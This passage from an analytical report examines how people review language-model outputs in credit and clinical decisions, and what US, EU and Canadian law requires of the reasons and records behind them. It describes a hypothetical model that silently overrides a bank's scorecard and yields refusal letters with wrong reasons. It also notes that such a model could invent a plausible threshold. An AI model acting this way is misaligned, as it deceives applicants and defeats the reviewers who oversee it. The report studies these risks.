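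Checking an extracted input against the notes is more like the logic question, because the answer is on the page, while judging whether a risk of 13.3% is right is more like the loan. This is a reason to show reviewers the source passages. Showing less of a model's analysis can also help. Li and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions when an algorithm chose which parts of GPT-4's analysis to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted.

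Quoted evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw a language model's answers. When a cited source appeared to support the answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The comparison depends on the participants' own judgments of the sources, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been harder to spot anyway. Still, the quotations in designs like the billing contract could have the same effect on reviewers.

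Other clinical evidence supports this. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Reviewers may need something other than an explanation that defends the result. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) notes that studies often lack convincing evidence that written explanations help people detect errors, and proposes using language models as devil's advocates that challenge those explanations.

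People may also not use the evidence they receive. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a model's answer into claims and compares each with evidence from scientific papers, much as LEDGER links an agent's claims to its work. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. They valued such checks in principle, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface limited how many they did.

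The evidence on speed is mixed. In a Scandinavian trial that Hölter and colleagues cite, an aid for medical coding cut the median time for longer texts by 46% but did not significantly improve accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes a trial of treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Neither trial measured how long it takes to find a mistake in an audit record, so a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch overrides doesn't yet know how many minutes per patient to allow.

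## What the law requires of reasons and records

Lenders must give reasons and keep records even if no one has shown that reviewers can find mistakes in them. Most of these rules were written with scorecards, loan officers and doctors in mind, so applying them to a language model that calls a tool takes some interpretation.

### Refusing a loan in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in American lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on notices, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant missed the minimum score or didn't meet its internal standards.

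The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons given for a refusal to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". If a scorecard led to the refusal, the notice may list only factors in the scorecard, and it can't leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

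Suppose a bank's scorecard gives a woman 640 points, and the pass mark is 620. A language model then reads her bank statements, finds that her freelance income varies a lot from month to month, and recommends refusal, which the bank follows. The bank's software drafts the refusal notice from the scorecard, as it always does, and lists her two worst factors, which are her debt ratio and her short credit history.

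Both statements are true, and both match the scorecard's attribution, so the letter would get full marks for value, sign and rank accuracy. It still breaks the rule, because she passed the scorecard. The reasons have to come from the part of the process that she failed:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| She failed the scorecard | The factors scored |
| She passed, but the lender refused her after a judgmental review of her record | The factors in that review, even if the scorecard also used them |
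| Her score fell in a grey band, and the lender refused her after a review | Both |
| An automatic rule refused her, for example because of a bankruptcy | That specific factor |

The notice should have named her irregular income. As it stands, she might pay off her debts, apply again and get another refusal.

Regulation B treats a system as judgmental unless it is a credit scoring system that meets statistical standards, including development on data about past applicants and regular revalidation. A general language model reading bank statements is unlikely to meet those standards, so the bank would probably struggle to argue that the model's review isn't judgmental. The category doesn't fit perfectly, since the interpretation describes a judgmental system's reasons as factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", and here there may be no such person. Calling the model a second scoring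 system wouldn't help the bank, because the applicant failed that system and not the scorecard.

The harder problem is finding out what the model's reasons were. The bank can read its scorecard, but it has only the model's own account of why it recommended refusal, and Mayne and colleagues found that such accounts are only partly informative. A bank that lets a model override a scorecard therefore takes on a duty it can't easily show it has met. For lending, this seems a strong argument against unrestricted overrides. To catch irregular income, the bank could have the model extract a measure of it and then use a fixed rule to decide.

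A silent override is worse, because the bank may not know that the applicant passed. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors in notices, but the CFPB defines these as mechanical, electronic or clerical errors that happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. A lender that compares every notice with the scorecard's raw output would have a better case than one that never checked.

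### Choosing the principal reasons

Even when the scorecard does decide, the law leaves some choice about which reasons to give. The official interpretation accepts two methods by name. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases it reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two can disagree, as in this invented example:

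| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 45 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, a rejected credit applicant is 15 points short on her debt ratio and 10 on her credit history. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points short on her debt ratio and 30 on her credit history, so the main reason for her rejection changes from debt ratio to credit history. A notice giving either one as the main reason would be lawful.

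Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a similar reversal in a simulation. The simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and had used 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency contributed most to the shortfall when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When the same model compared the same applicant with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and had used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most.

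The interpretation allows other methods only if their results are "substantially similar" to those of one of the two it names, but it doesn't define that term. Shanklin and colleagues found that criteria for a faithful explanation can conflict, so a lender should record its comparison group along with the reasons. Without that record, an auditor who recalculates the reasons may get a different list and wrongly conclude that the model made up the original.

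Lenders also can't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal by copying the factors that a credit bureau supplies with its score, though they must still disclose those factors under another federal law. An orchestrating model that receives the bureau's factors alongside the scorecard's result could easily confuse the two.

### What remains of Circular 2023-03

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that they couldn't rely on a reason from the checklists in its sample forms if it didn't accurately reflect why they had refused someone. The bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with an earlier one about refusals based on complex algorithms, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

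The withdrawal changes little for lenders, because the main point is also in the regulation's own appendix. According to a copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, a lender doesn't comply by ticking the closest factor on the form if it used a different one. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

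The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none to the rules on reasons. Those rules also appear unchanged in the amended text, the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

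One change does matter for letters written by models. The bureau removed the provisions that supported liability for *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Van den Bulck and colleagues' small model misdescribed the most important factor more often for women than for men, although their sex itself did not affect its descriptions. Such a pattern is now harder to challenge as discrimination under Regulation B, but each letter that gives a false principal reason for refusing credit still breaks the notice rule.

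### What a lender has to keep

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, along with the notice, the reasons and the recorded information it used to evaluate the application. For most business credit, the period is 12 months.

Under an exception for computerized decisions, a lender that enters items from a written application into a system that decides mechanically on those items alone can keep just the items it entered. That made sense when a clerk typed in an income from a form. If a language model extracts the income from 40 pages of bank statements, a record of the extracted number lets an auditor rerun the scorecard but not check the number. Whether the exception covers this case is debatable, since its wording refers to items "from a written application".

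The exception shouldn't apply when the model's recommendation influenced the decision, because the lender then relied on more than the entered items. The bank statements and the recommendation would also be information used in the evaluation. Even so, the retention rule doesn't expressly require the lender to keep the tool's version or raw output, so a lender that complies may still lack the records a reviewer needs to detect an override.

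### Who decides under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

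In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also found that counting only the bank's step would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation and the bank might be unable to give one.

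The ruling didn't concern language models, but its reasoning suggests who decides when a tool scores and a model relays:

- If the scorecard recommends refusal, the model passes this on and the loan officer almost always agrees, the score is the decision. The model's fluent summary doesn't change that.
- If the model replaces the score with its own view and the officer almost always agrees, the decision is the model's recommendation.
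- If the officer reads the file and often reaches a different conclusion, the decision probably isn't solely automated.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly", but a lender can at least count how often its officers depart from the score and from the model. A policy that lets officers make the final decision is weak evidence if they never depart from either.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the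 information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

This goes further than Regulation B, under which "debt ratio" can be a sufficient reason. A European lender might have to write that the applicant would have passed with a debt ratio of 38% instead of 46%. A language model can help put this into plain words, but the 38% should come from rerunning the scorecard. The language model could easily invent a plausible threshold, and the applicant would have no way of noticing.

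The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard its output. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right.

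The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a hand-written points table on its own could fall outside it. Adding a language model that extracts the inputs or makes recommendations probably brings the combined system within the Act's scope.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A lender's deadline depends on the outcome of that proposal.

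### Supervising models in banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The new guidance describes sound practice, such as validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and documenting it. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get a model changed.

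The definition of a model divides up the arrangement in an awkward way:

| Component | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Statistical credit scorecard | Generally yes |
| Decision table with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it | No |
| Orchestrating language model | No, because generative and agentic AI are excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |

A bank could therefore validate its scorecard as the guidance recommends, but the guidance doesn't specifically address how a language model extracts the inputs or reports the result. It leaves the choice of suitable controls for the excluded systems to the bank's own risk management. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The agencies expect the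 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its version of *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announces plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. A separate OCC framework for examiners (2026) covers what it calls "Super Intelligence" in credit decisions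 and other business, with sections on human controls, testing, and documentation and auditability.

These questions may cover the parts of the arrangement that the April guidance leaves out. Still, having a policy on overrides doesn't show that a bank follows it or that its notices give the right reasons. To check the notices, an examiner could take a sample of refusals, rerun the scorecard on the stored inputs and look for applicants who passed.

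Canada's Guideline E-23 defines models more broadly, including AI and machine learning methods, so a language model isn't excluded merely for being generative. The guideline will apply to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. In July 2026, Friesen wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that these institutions had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

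### When a doctor can review the basis

In the United States, the legal question for clinical software is usually whether it counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Failing this condition doesn't make the software illegal, but the FDA can then regulate it as a device.

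The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language and let doctors see the patient information behind a recommendation. The agency also became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

A points table suits this test well. The 76-year-old woman's doctor can see the seven inputs, the lines in the patient's notes that support them, the points and the treatment threshold of 2. But if the orchestrating model writes its advice after reading both the score and the notes, the table is only part of the basis for that advice. If the model advises against an anticoagulant because of a fall recorded in the notes, the doctor can't review the full basis unless the advice mentions the fall.

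The test concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can pass it without showing that doctors actually review the basis for the software's advice or find mistakes when they do. The 46 physicians in the experiment described earlier could review the cited sources, but they still accepted most of the wrong advice that a source appeared to support.
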